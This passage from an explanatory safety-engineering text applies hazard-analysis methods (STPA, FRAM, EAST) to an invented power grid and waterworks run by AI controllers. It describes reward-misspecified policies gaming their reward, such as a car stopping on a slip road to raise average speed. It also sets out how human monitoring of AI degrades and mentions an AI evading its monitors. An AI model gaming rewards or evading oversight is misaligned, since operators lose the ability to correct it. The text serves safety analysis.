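Pruning can also remove the most important context. The first cut assumed that crews work only on lines that are out of service, but a crew can go to the wrong line and work on one that is in service, and someone may die as a result. The analyst should therefore record the reason for each cut so that a colleague who knows how crews actually work can challenge it.

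The full table also shows conflicts that are hard to see one cell at a time. Suppose a line is above its limit, another line is out of service, neither the generators nor switching can relieve the overload in time, and the next circuits due to be disconnected supply a hospital. The controller must either cut off the hospital or let the overload continue, so no rule for choosing among its commands can satisfy both constraints. The company has to change something else, for example by putting the hospital on its own circuit so that the controller can disconnect neighbouring customers without cutting off the hospital.

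Leveson and Thomas's basic procedure requires a context for every unsafe control action, but not a context table. For a small system, careful discussion with the operators may be enough. The table is more useful when several conditions interact, or when the company wants to check an automatic decision rule against every case.

### Step 4: a line that trips although nothing failed

To write a loss scenario, the analyst starts from an unsafe command, or from a safe command that does not have its intended effect, and works back to the causes. The controller may have lost power, its decision rule may be flawed, another controller may have given it a bad instruction, or its process model may not match the real grid. Carlucci and colleagues note that a correct command can also lead to a hazard if the equipment does not execute it properly or the process does not respond as expected.

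One line in the town has a limit of 100 megawatts (MW). The relay trips the line after 10 minutes above that limit. One evening the flow jumps to 120 MW.

| Minute | Event | Actual flow | Flow on the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The flow rises above the limit | 120 MW | Below 100 MW |
| 2 | The new reading arrives from the line | 120 MW | 120 MW |
| 3 | The AI controller finishes its calculation and proposes a generator change | 120 MW | 120 MW |
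| 8 | The operator approves, and the generators begin to change output | 120 MW | 120 MW |
| 10 | The relay trips the line | 110 MW just before the trip | 120 MW |

The generators can lower the flow by 5 MW a minute, so they need 4 minutes to remove 20 MW. Before that, transmitting the readings (telemetry) takes 2 minutes, the calculation 1 and the approval 5. The whole response therefore takes 12 minutes, but the line trips after 10. The 110 MW it is still carrying then shifts to other lines, and an analyst would need to analyse separately whether this starts a spreading outage.

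A list of component failures would not explain this trip, because every part worked as its designers intended. The readings arrived at their usual speed, the calculation was right, the operator checked the proposal carefully, the generators responded at their rated speed and the relay protected the line.

The AI controller also made its proposal in time. Without the approval step, the sequence would have taken 7 minutes. The analyst can file the scenario under "safe command, late effect", or under "too late" if they treat the operator's approval as part of issuing the command. The choice of heading matters much less than finding the delay.

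### Turning the delay into constraints

If approval takes *a* minutes and the line is *x* MW above its limit, the overload clears in time only if

2 + 1 + *a* + *x*/5 ≤ 10.

For a 20 MW overload, the operator therefore has at most 3 minutes.

| Overload | Time the generators need | Longest possible approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 20 MW | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 30 MW | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
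| 35 MW | 7 minutes | None |

A five-minute approval is therefore quick enough only for overloads of up to 10 MW. Above 35 MW, the generators are too slow even with no approval step. These figures leave no margin. To finish a minute early, a company would have to cut each approval time by a minute. The figures also assume that the relay always waits 10 minutes, but real relays may trip sooner when the overload is heavier.

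The analyst can now replace "early enough" with specific constraints:

- The AI controller must not rely on a generator change that cannot finish before the line trips.
- Each proposal must show the operator how long she has to decide. For the 20 MW overload, she has until minute 6.
- If she has not decided by then, the overload must still clear before the line trips.
- Before carrying out an approved command, the AI controller must check it against the latest readings. When the operator approved the change at minute 8, the reading behind the proposal was eight minutes old.
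- Neither the operator nor the AI controller may repeat a generator change until its effect could have reached the screen.

The last of these constraints comes from the final row of the timeline. At minute 10 the generators have already removed 10 MW, but the screen still shows the flow from minute 8. An operator who sees 120 MW might conclude that the command had no effect and order a second change. If the line stayed in service, the flow could then fall to 80 MW, with the gas plant running harder than necessary.

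The company could meet the third constraint by letting the AI controller make generator changes without approval, or by letting the generators start the change while the operator decides and reverse it if she refuses. Faster telemetry alone is not enough, because even instant readings would reduce the total only to 10 minutes, which is exactly when the line trips.

It could also sign contracts with factories that are willing to lose power at short notice. If disconnecting them takes a minute, the AI controller could wait until minute 8 and still have a minute to spare. But factories would then lose power in cases where the generators would have been enough if approval had come sooner. Each of these options changes who may command what, so the analyst has to go back to the control structure and repeat step 3.

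### Published analyses of power systems

Researchers have found delays of this kind on a much smaller scale. Rosewater and Williams (2015), in *Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage*, analysed a grid-connected battery of between 3 and 30 kilowatt-hours, intended for residential areas. They worked with the unnamed vendor to choose three losses: injury, property damage, and cost overruns together with damage to the vendor's reputation. For the third, they set a target that no more than 10% of the first units should need a technician within a year.

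Rosewater and Williams derived six hazards from those losses, such as exposure to dangerous voltage and a build-up of flammable gas. They then examined one control loop in detail. In this loop, a battery management system measures the cells and reports to an energy management system. The energy management system sets a power level for the inverter, which controls the current to the battery. Rosewater and Williams considered four control actions under each of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, which gave 16 entries, and developed four of those entries into scenarios.

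In one scenario, the highest cell voltage reaches the energy management system late. A slow measurement filter, an overloaded processor or a full communication buffer could cause the delay. Rosewater and Williams give the example of a battery that must not exceed its maximum voltage for more than two seconds. The designers can divide this time among the filter, the processor and the communication channel in whatever way is cheapest, much as the grid company can divide its ten minutes.

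In another of their examples, a software update replaces the energy management system's process model with one for a different type of battery. The system then issues power commands unsuitable for the installed battery, even though no signal is delayed and no part is broken. They suggest having the software check the battery type before starting, requiring the technician to enter the battery's serial number, or having the battery management system take over limiting the current.

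Rosewater and Williams conclude that STPA may be more cost-effective than probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe accidents would be. They did not measure the cost of either method, and they say further research is needed. Their paper is more persuasive in showing that STPA produces specific design questions, such as how quickly the voltage measurement drifts and how often to recalibrate it.

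*System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Hazard Analysis in Complex Systems* (Karatzas and Chassiakos, 2020) examines software that schedules household appliances so that homes do not draw too much power at once. A "load balancer" uses demand forecasts to make the schedule. One unsafe control action is a schedule whose total power exceeds the capacity limit, so the grid cannot supply it. In the matching scenario, the scheduling algorithm uses a higher limit than the real one. In another scenario, the load balancer schedules the same appliance more than once because it wrongly registers the request as rejected. The operator in the town makes a similar mistake when she repeats a generator change because its effect hasn't reached her screen.

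*Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2023) examines voltage control on a local distribution network, where solar inverters adjust their reactive power. Reactive power carries no net energy but raises or lowers the voltage. The researchers found that changing the setting too late could make the voltage oscillate. They traced the late change to delayed measurements, and the delay to a home wireless network that could be slow because of poor design or jamming by an attacker.

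They could not work out on paper how bad the oscillations would be, because that depends on the length of the delay, what the other controllers are doing and the condition of the grid. So they turned the scenario into a test specification. The test starts with a normal supply of 230 volts, plus or minus 10%, and delays the measurements by, for example, 100 milliseconds or one second. The tester then changes the local load, measures the voltage at every customer, and repeats the test with different numbers of affected buildings in different places. The paper doesn't report any results, but a test specification is still a useful result of a hazard analysis when the calculation is more complicated than adding four delays.

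None of these three studies covers a controller that switches high-voltage lines. Other work covers power stations. Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, used STPA within a probabilistic assessment of the backup cooling for the refuelling pool at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. His case study combines the two methods, whereas Rosewater and Williams present them as alternatives. A document published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, suggests that STPA could help simplify the regulator's guidance on digital control systems.

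### Common mistakes

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reports an attempt to do STPA with ChatGPT, including an analysis of electricity demand management. Asked for unsafe control actions, ChatGPT gave some useful ones, such as a local controller raising demand while a central controller tries to reduce it. It also listed "improper feedback interpretation", which is a reason for giving a wrong command and so belongs in step 4. The question itself wrongly named "excess capacity demand" as the control action, when it is a condition that calls for a command.

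A similar mistake in step 1 is to list a cause as a hazard, like the stuck dosing valve at the waterworks. In the town, an analyst who listed "telemetry failure" and "operator distracted" would miss the evening when the line tripped even though the telemetry worked and the operator paid attention.

Leaving out the context is a mistake in step 3. "The AI controller disconnects customers, causing a loss of supply" describes a result but not the circumstances that make the command wrong. Reversing it produces the constraint "the AI controller must not disconnect customers", which would ban disconnection even as a last resort. The context should also describe the true state of the grid. An entry such as "opens a line when its process model wrongly shows room on the others" covers only one cause and omits cases where the controller has the right information but a bad decision rule.

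Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake in step 4 is to list single factors instead of writing a scenario. "Slow telemetry", "slow approval" and "slow generators" would make a plausible list for the town. But each delay is well under 10 minutes, so an engineer who checked them one at a time could pass them all, even though their total is too long.

Another mistake is to leave an unsafe control action out of the table because the analyst assumes the operator would reject it. Leveson and Thomas discuss a similar argument about aircraft brakes, that a failure of automatic braking can be omitted because the pilots can brake by hand. They keep such entries because a safeguard may not work or may not be enough, and they analyse the human controller in the same way as the machine.

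The grid operator's "approve" command can also go wrong. She may fail to approve a generator change that the line needs, approve closing a line while a crew is working on it, or approve a good proposal too late. The analyst then looks for the reasons, which may have little to do with carelessness. Perhaps company procedure requires her to phone the northern station before approving any change, and the call takes three of her five minutes. Telling her to hurry would save little time. If the company let her call after approving the change, the whole sequence would take nine minutes and the line would stay in service.

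## Analysing controllers that learn and supervision that weakens

STPA works for the town's grid controller whether engineers wrote its decision rule or trained it. If the company buys a learned policy with the same three commands, the 14 unsafe control actions stay on the list, because opening a line when the other lines can't carry its power is dangerous however the controller chose the command. The difficulty begins in step 4, where the analyst has to explain why the controller would issue an unsafe command.

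### What step 4 takes for granted

An analyst can read a written control algorithm, the part of a controller that chooses commands based on its model of the world. If the rule for disconnecting customers doesn't mention hospitals, she can see the omission. She cannot inspect a learned policy this way, so *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of STPA for such policies.

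The process model is usually just as hidden, though some designs expose part of it. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a grid-switching controller with a separate network that predicts the risk of overload after each possible action. The controller uses these predictions to shortlist actions and adjust the policy's scores for them. An analyst could compare the predictions with a power-flow simulation and find cases where they imply spare capacity on a line that has none, but would still not know what else the policy responds to. According to the paper, the predictor also needs work on larger grids, and more specialised methods did better on a 118-substation test case.

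STPA users also tend to assume that a controller will behave next year as it did when the company approved it. This assumption is reasonable for a relay, but a supplier may retrain a learned control policy every few months.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Engineers often train control policies by reinforcement learning. The policy acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step, and changes to increase the total. Later rewards usually count for less. Senczyszyn and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step for a drone, which gives a reward 100 steps away 37% of its full weight. If a water company used the same factor with one-minute steps, harm that appeared six hours after a bad chlorine dose would get less than 3% of its full weight. The policy would learn to treat such harm as nearly irrelevant, even though nobody at the company had decided that it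 was.

The reward can also measure the wrong thing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a simulated motorway where trained cars join the traffic from a slip road. The designers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. A trained car learns to stop on the slip road and stay there. This keeps the average speed high because cars on the motorway don't have to slow down to let others in, but the cars stuck behind the trained one never complete their journeys.

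An example with invented figures shows how keeping cars on the slip road can raise the average speed. Suppose eight cars are on the motorway and two are on the slip road. If the two merge, all ten drive at 22 metres a second. If the two stop on the slip road, the other eight drive at 30, and the average across all ten is 24.

The traffic example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), which sorts such errors into three types. The last column gives invented cases for the town.

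| Type | What is wrong with the reward | Possible case in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It counts the right things in the wrong proportions | Gas costs so many points that the policy disconnects customers to save fuel |
| Ontological | It measures something else in place of the real aim | It rewards a low average load, which can hide one overloaded line |
| Scope | It covers only part of the system | It counts overloads on the three northern lines but not on the town's own cables |

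The 2022 study tested nine deliberately mis-specified rewards. In five cases, the trained policy did badly on the real aim. In four, its behaviour changed suddenly as the researchers increased the model's capacity. Because the researchers chose faulty rewards on purpose, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often engineers make such mistakes. The sudden changes matter more to an analyst, because a small policy that passes its tests is weak evidence about a larger one trained on the same reward.

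To turn a bad reward into a loss scenario, the analyst has to say who holds the false belief. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the people in charge, who think the AI system pursues X when its reward was for X′, and whose tests did not distinguish the two. The remedy is to test the cases where X and X′ differ. For the town, these are evenings when the average load is low but one line is over its limit.

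### Conditions unlike the training data

A policy with a sound reward can still go wrong when the power grid no longer resembles the simulator. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates five things that can change. The study used a small grid world, where a program moves square by square towards a target while avoiding obstacles. An analyst can use these five as prompts, though the infrastructure examples here are inferences.

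| What changes | Change in the study | Possible change in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The program starts on a different side | The controller takes over with one line already out |
| Response to actions | Obstacles that stood still begin to move | The generators change output at 3 MW a minute instead of 5 |
| Reward | The points for moving, collisions and success change | The company puts a new price on disconnecting customers |
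| Observations | The program's view acquires an offset | A replacement sensor reads slightly low |
| Running of the policy | Rounding alters the scores behind each choice | The supplier compresses the policy to fit a cheaper computer |

The slower generators would make a safeguard from the earlier analysis ineffective. Removing 20 MW would take nearly seven minutes instead of four, so the three-minute approval, which was just quick enough before, would be too slow.

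When conditions change, a policy may perform worse because it responds poorly to the new conditions or because it lacks accurate information about them. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) helps to separate these causes. The researchers tested trained grid-control policies, with no further training, under more erratic electricity demand. They ran 50 combinations of policy and scenario with each of three sources of information about demand: an uncorrected forecast, a forecast corrected with measurements, and the true values.

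The simulated grid survived all 3,000 steps in 90% of runs with the uncorrected forecast, 96% with the corrected forecast and 98% with the true values. The share of steps with a warning on a transmission line was 3.8%, 3.2% and 2.6% respectively. The policies were the same throughout, so better information prevented most of the early failures. The survival rates differ by at most four runs out of 50, and a larger change in demand might have exposed weaknesses in the policies themselves. Still, the result is a reason to check a policy's inputs before retraining it.

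### Retraining as a command

Retraining can fix these problems but also cause new ones. It makes sense to include it in the control structure as a command from the supplier or the grid company to the AI controller, and to analyse it like any other command. Barrett and colleagues do something similar for an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages. Their unsafe control actions include updating the agent unnecessarily, which could cause errors elsewhere, and updating it too late.

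In the town, an unnecessary update might improve how the policy handles summer peaks but worsen how it handles winter ones. An update could also arrive in the middle of an overload. Afterwards, the operators' own process model may be out of date. If the old policy tended to propose needless disconnections, they will have learned to reject them, and may go on doing so when the new policy is right. A sensible constraint is that approval covers only one version of the policy, and no update goes live until the company has repeated the tests and told the operators what has changed.

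### RL-STPA and the drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues designed RL-STPA to find loss scenarios by experiment. The analyst defines losses and hazards as usual, then divides the mission into subtasks based on its phases, groups of situations in which the policy behaves similarly, and expert advice. The policy still trains on the whole mission, but the analyst tests it on one subtask at a time.

The analyst repeats each test with disturbances of varying severity, such as sensor noise, late readings, slow motors or wind. From the results, she identifies the range of conditions in which the policy performs well enough and lists its weaknesses. Engineers change the reward or the training programme to address them, then she tests again.

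The demonstration used a simulated drone, modelled on a small quadcopter, that delivers packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and drop its package within half a metre of the target. The researchers trained one policy for the whole flight, using 20 million time steps. They divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They reported results only for obstacle avoidance, where the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point on the other side, with 20 attempts in each condition.

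| Condition | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, wind 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% |

The researchers blamed most failures on the drone turning too little or too much to avoid obstacles. With three trees it turned too little, and in a 9 m/s wind it made both errors. They concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds up to 4.5 m/s among obstacles of constant size.

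That conclusion is too generous. Even in still air with one tree, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres, which is on the researchers' own list of hazards. The success rate didn't reflect this because the drone didn't hit anything. Twenty attempts are also very few. A 95% success rate means only one failure, and a drone with a true failure rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

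To correct the weaknesses, Senczyszyn and colleagues added training stages of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close. They leave the results for future work, so they demonstrate finding hazards but not removing them. They acknowledge that the method can miss rare cases, that it finds correlations between conditions and failures without explaining the policy's decisions, and that a real drone may fail in ways the simulator cannot reproduce.

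Applying this method to a grid means extrapolating from this one drone. For the town, the subtasks might be relieving an overload, reconnecting customers and handing control back to the operator. The analyst could delay the readings, slow the generators and raise demand. Testing these three disturbances at six levels each gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, so running each combination 20 times would take 4,320 simulations per subtask. A computer could run that many, and far more simulations would be desirable.

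The method is also weaker for a grid than for a delivery flight, because a grid runs continuously and its operation has no obvious phases. Testing subtasks separately can also hide problems between them. A policy might pass a test by relieving every overload with the gas plant's spare output, then have none left when it needs to reconnect customers. In a waterworks, the analyst would have to run each test for hours of simulated time, until the dosed water had reached the taps.

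### How much STPA has to change

Senczyszyn and colleagues write that a learned policy calls for a "radically different approach" to modelling the control structure. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon had found that the steps of STPA "readily apply" to AI with a few adaptations, which they turned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

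They based it on three case studies. The first was a Dutch project to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, using a simple statistical model. The second was a Canadian project in which a reinforcement-learning policy sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, without anyone approving each dose. The third was storyboard artists' use of image generators. For each case, they drew three system boundaries and a control diagram for each boundary, nine diagrams in all.

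Their changes were modest. They widened the list of losses to include privacy and creativity, and added data collection and model development to the processes to analyse. They also sorted the unsafe control actions into three groups: malfunctions, bad design decisions or misuse, and poor communication. In one example, the developers of an image generator receive the wrong safety requirements, or receive the right ones too late to meet them before launch. Testing the trained model would not reveal that cause.

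The insulin policy is the closest to a grid controller. Rismani and colleagues fit it into the standard diagram by treating its map of the environment as the process model and its reward model as the control algorithm. The diagram then includes each part of the policy, but it does not show how the policy will behave. Knowing the reward the policy was trained on does not solve this, because, as the car on the slip road shows, analysts can know the reward and still fail to foresee the behaviour.

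The two teams disagree largely because they drew their system boundaries in different places. Rismani and colleagues mostly treated the model as one component among doctors, developers and managers, and asked who controls whom. Senczyszyn and colleagues looked inside the model. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not control, and may not understand, what a model learns, which limits any analysis that draws its boundary around the model. Standard STPA was also enough for Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a generic AI developer, which likewise treated the coding agent as a single component.

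The analysis also depends on the kind of command the controller issues. A drone policy adjusts its flight continuously, so "obstacle avoidance" is the analyst's name for a pattern of behaviour. The town's controller issues separate commands such as "open this line", which an analyst can list without knowing how the policy chose them. For grids and waterworks, it therefore seems best to do the first three steps as usual and use disturbance tests in step 4.

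Neither team compared its method with the other's. The phrase "readily apply" describes the analysts' own experience. They could complete the steps with help from experts on each project, but this does not show that they found the most important hazards.

### When the operator is slower than the controller

Testing reduces the number of bad commands, and a human supervisor is supposed to catch the rest. Barrett and colleagues examine how that supervision can go wrong. In their model, a person is the controller, and the AI system is part of what that person controls. They leave out AI systems that act as automatic controllers, so their work covers how the operator controls the town's AI controller, but not how the AI controls the lines.

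In one of their loss scenarios, the control algorithm, meaning the person's way of deciding, is too slow. If the AI system acts faster than she can respond, she has to predict what it will do, and she will probably do this badly if the system is complex. This mostly leads to unsafe control actions with the wrong timing or duration, where she stops the system too late or lets it continue for too long.

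Suppose the grid company lets the AI controller change generator output without approval, while the operator watches and can interrupt. Readings take two minutes to reach her, and she needs another minute to decide. If the controller issues a wrong command every ten seconds, it will have issued 18 before she can stop it. If output changes by 5 MW a minute, it will have moved 15 MW in the wrong direction.

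The damage depends on the speed of the process multiplied by the total delay, and the operator can shorten that delay by less than a minute by concentrating harder. She therefore needs to set a limit beforehand. If the controller may move no more than 10 MW without approval, it has to stop after two minutes, just as the first bad reading reaches her screen. A runtime shield, a separate check on the controller's commands, could enforce that limit.

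Stopping the controller may not undo the harm either. In their STPA of a coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues describe a safety team that shuts the agent down only after it has produced harmful output, because a signal arrived late or a procedure took too long. Parts of the agent's work may also continue after the shutdown. In the town, a line the controller opened stays open until somebody closes it.

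Operators sometimes don't intervene even when they have time. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may be unwilling to switch off an AI system because their organisation has come to depend on it. An analyst at Hwaseong could ask whether the treatment plant's 25 staff can run it by hand, and when they last tried.

Barrett and colleagues call their table of causes preliminary, and they tested it only on the invented intelligence agency. They also warn that people can misread a long period without accidents as proof that safeguards were unnecessary. STPA can record "the operator no longer checks proposals" as a cause, but it is less suited to describing how a careful operator gradually stopped checking.

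### FRAM, and approvals that get faster each month

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, is meant for gradual changes of this kind. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) lists its four principles. Success and failure come from the same kinds of behaviour. People constantly make approximate adjustments to get their work done. Some outcomes emerge from the whole system and have no single source. Ordinary variations in different tasks can reinforce one another, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance.

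The analyst lists the system's functions, meaning the activities that make it work, and describes each by up to six aspects. The aspects of the operator's approval of a generator change might be as follows.

| Aspect | Meaning | Entry for "approve a generator change" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity | A proposal from the AI controller |
| Output | What it produces | An approved or rejected command |
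| Precondition | What must be true first | Current line readings are on the screen |
| Resource | What it uses | The operator's attention |
| Control | What regulates it | Company procedure; comments from the supervisor's monthly review |
| Time | What limits its timing | Minutes left before the line trips |

Functions are coupled when the output of one supplies an aspect of another. For example, the supervisor's monthly review produces comments that help control the approvals. The analyst then asks how each output normally varies in precision and timing, and what happens if several vary at once.

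Suppose approvals take five minutes in January, including a three-minute call to the northern power station. In February the operators start making the call after they approve, and the time falls to two minutes. By June it is 30 seconds, because they have also stopped comparing proposals with the line readings. The controller has nearly always been right, and they have more proposals to deal with.

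The February change made the town safer, but the later changes made the check worthless. A chart of approval times would show steady improvement across all of them. The shorter times are also an improvement by the standard of the earlier STPA, because five minutes was too slow for a 20 MW overload and 30 seconds is well inside the three-minute limit.

FRAM is qualitative, but invented numbers help show how small changes combine. In this example, one proposal in 100 is bad, the supervisor reviews 20 proposals a month, and she recognises every bad one she reviews.

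| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 300 |
| Bad proposals | 1 | 3 |
| Share of bad proposals the operators miss | 10% | 50% |
| Share of proposals the supervisor does not review | 80% | 93% |
| Bad approvals that nobody notices | 0.08 | 1.4 |

Unnoticed bad approvals rise 17.5-fold, from about one a year to more than one a month, even though the policy is no worse, the operators are keeping up, and the supervisor is doing as many reviews as before.

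There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when there are too many. It cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which people in aviation cross-checked less when they had automated recommendations and followed some that they would not have made themselves. But it cites research on judges in Kentucky too, who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. Operators might likewise come to ignore an AI controller, so the analyst should consider drift towards both too much reliance and too little.

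Operators may face more time pressure as the tools develop. Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that the Dutch GridOptions tool will need to cover several time horizons, from planning to real time. Operators may have only minutes to review a live plan, which is less time than they have for the next day's plan.

### How safeguards weaken together

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the coding agent at their generic AI company. They modelled four activities: a developer using the agent, the agent writing code, the company checking and adopting the code, and a monitoring team reviewing the agent's sessions. Two background functions supplied computing equipment and set the rules. The developer's activity included reflexive approval, which means accepting the agent's actions without reading them because the risk seems too small to justify the trouble of checking.

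They found four ways for the company to lose control although every part works as designed. The examples from power and water are inference.

- **Correlated drift.** Exceptions accumulate, and staff switch off alarms that never find anything. All the safeguards loosen at once because they respond to the same pressure to work faster. In the town, the managers who want quicker approvals may also be the ones who decide how many proposals the supervisor reviews.
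- **A sudden change of model.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, while its monitors remain set for the old one. A retrained grid policy creates the same gap.
- **Saturation.** The agent's code becomes part of the material that reviewers use to judge what is normal. A waterworks would have this problem if it reset its alarm limits each year from the average dose, once the AI controller had been choosing the doses.
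- **Anchored review.** The agent explains its code, and the reviewer reads the explanation first, then looks for confirmation. This can happen to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. A grid company could show its operators the line readings before the controller's reasons.

FRAM calls for observing how people actually do the job, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they cannot say whether any of these patterns has occurred. They also had to set aside the method's assumption that technology varies little, because an AI agent's output varies as much as a person's and arrives much faster. Because FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, it would be the wrong method for an AI system that was deliberately evading its monitors.

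They recommend that AI developers track how long staff take to act on an alert, how much work each reviewer has, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force and for how long. A grid company could keep the same records, along with approval times and the share of proposals that its operators reject. The rejection rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it falls if the policy improves but also if the operators stop reading the proposals. The company could tell which is happening by putting proposals with known faults into simulator training and counting how many the operators catch.

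## Mapping tasks, actors and information in a water utility, and breaking the links

An operator who checks every proposal carefully can still approve a bad one if the readings she needs never reach her. An analyst can look for such gaps by mapping who passes which information to whom, then removing one connection at a time. The mapping method comes from Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), a set of methods for describing how people and machines work together.

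Stanton and Harvey added the removal step, which they called "broken links" (EAST-BL), in their 2017 paper *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*. They dislike the term "human error" and prefer to describe accidents as failures to pass on information. For example, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, and nobody had told the bridge they were open. At Kegworth in 1989, the pilots of an airliner shut down the wrong engine because the aircraft had not shown them clearly which one was on fire.

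Stanton and Harvey stretch the idea in their account of the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. The driver passed a red signal and sped up, and they blame the signals for not getting the message to him. An analyst could describe almost any missed signal this way, so the theory would be hard to disprove. It is still useful in practice because it leads the analyst to examine the signal, which a railway can move, instead of examining only the driver.

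### Three maps of one waterworks

EAST describes a system as three networks. The task network shows activities and the information that passes between them. The social network shows the agents (people, machines or organisations) and who communicates with whom. The information network shows pieces of information and which of them are linked.

Take an invented waterworks with five tasks:

| Task | What it involves | Who or what does it |
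|---|---|---|
| A. Demand forecasting | Predicting how much water customers will use | Forecasting software |
| B. Pump scheduling | Deciding when to pump, and how much | AI controller for the pumps |
| C. Disinfectant dosing | Setting the chlorine dose | AI controller for dosing |
| D. Quality monitoring | Measuring the treated water | Chlorine analyser; laboratory technician |
| E. Operator supervision | Watching the plant and overruling the AI controllers | Control-room operators |

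Eight links join the tasks:

| Link | Information it carries |
|---|---|
| A to B | Expected demand |
| B to C | Expected flow, so that the dose can match it |
| B to D | Pumping times, so that the technician knows when to take samples |
| C to D | The current dose |
| D to C | Chlorine readings |
| D to E | Chlorine readings and alarms |
| E to B | Instructions about pumping |
| E to C | Instructions about the dose |

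The nodes in the same plant's social network are actors rather than tasks. The analyser sends its readings to the operators' screens, and the technician telephones the operators with laboratory results. Both social links carry information along the single task link from D to E. If the analyser's connection fails, the operators still get the technician's results, but perhaps only once a day.

To combine the networks, the analyst marks which agents hold each piece of information and which tasks use it. For example, the analyser, the dosing controller and the operators all hold the chlorine level, and tasks C, D and E use it. She can then find what a link should carry by checking what information its two ends share.

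Stanton and Harvey built their networks for a training exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles attacking Royal Navy ships. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, so it is difficult to fly accurately at that height. The Navy raised the minimum height after a jet struck the sea in 2000, and again when pilots with less low-flying experience joined the programme.

An expert on the exercise gave the researchers two interviews and commented on drafts of the diagrams. The final model had 7 agents with 19 links, 10 tasks with 12 links, and 25 pieces of information with 50 links. One of the agents was the sea, which affects the pilot but cannot respond to anyone. Someone analyzing a water utility could likewise include the river as an agent.

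A full EAST study uses recordings of people talking at work to show how often each link is used. The Hawk study had no recordings, so a link between two people who speak every minute looks the same as one between people who speak once a year. Stanton and Harvey accept this loss of detail because recording a working system is slow and can disrupt it. Recording would also be impossible for a waterworks that has not been built.

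### Measuring the network

Density is the share of possible links that actually exist. If *g* is the number of nodes and *L* the number of one-way links,

density = *L* / [*g*(*g* − 1)].

The waterworks has 8 links out of a possible 5 × 4 = 20, so its density is 0.40. By the same formula, the Hawk study's social network has a density of 0.45 and its task network 0.13. In a denser network, information has more alternative routes but operators have more messages to read, so a high or low density is not good or bad by itself.

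The other measures apply to single nodes.

- **Degree** is the number of links into and out of a node. Dividing it by *g* − 1 gives the node's sociometric status.
- **Closeness** is (*g* − 1) divided by the sum of the shortest distances between the node and all the others. Each link counts as one step.
- **Betweenness** measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others. For every ordered pair of other nodes, the analyst finds the share of shortest routes that pass through it, then adds up the shares. Dividing the total by (*g* − 1)(*g* − 2) gives a value between 0 and 1.

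Stanton and Harvey calculate closeness from the distances outwards from a node. That works poorly here because no link leads to task A, so the other tasks cannot reach it and their sums are undefined. The table therefore uses inward distances, which show how quickly information from the rest of the plant can reach a task.

| Task | Links in | Links out | Sociometric status | Inward closeness | Betweenness |
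|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Forecasting | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | None | 0 |
| B. Pumping | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| C. Dosing | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| D. Monitoring | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| E. Supervision | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Task D lies on the only shortest route for four pairs (A to E, B to E, C to E and C to B), so its betweenness is 4/12 = 0.33. Task B lies on the only shortest route for three pairs (A to C, A to D and A to E). It also lies on one of the two shortest routes from E to D, which adds a half, so its betweenness is 3.5/12 = 0.29.

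Dosing has the highest closeness because information reaches it quickly, but almost no betweenness because little information passes through it. Betweenness describes a task's position in the flow of information, so an analyst who used it to rank danger would put dosing almost last, even though a bad dose could make customers ill.

Stanton and Harvey count a node as key if its sociometric status is more than one standard deviation above the mean. In the Hawk study, the key nodes were the pilot, among the agents, and two of the ten tasks: flying the aircraft safely and issuing the document that sets out the risk to life.

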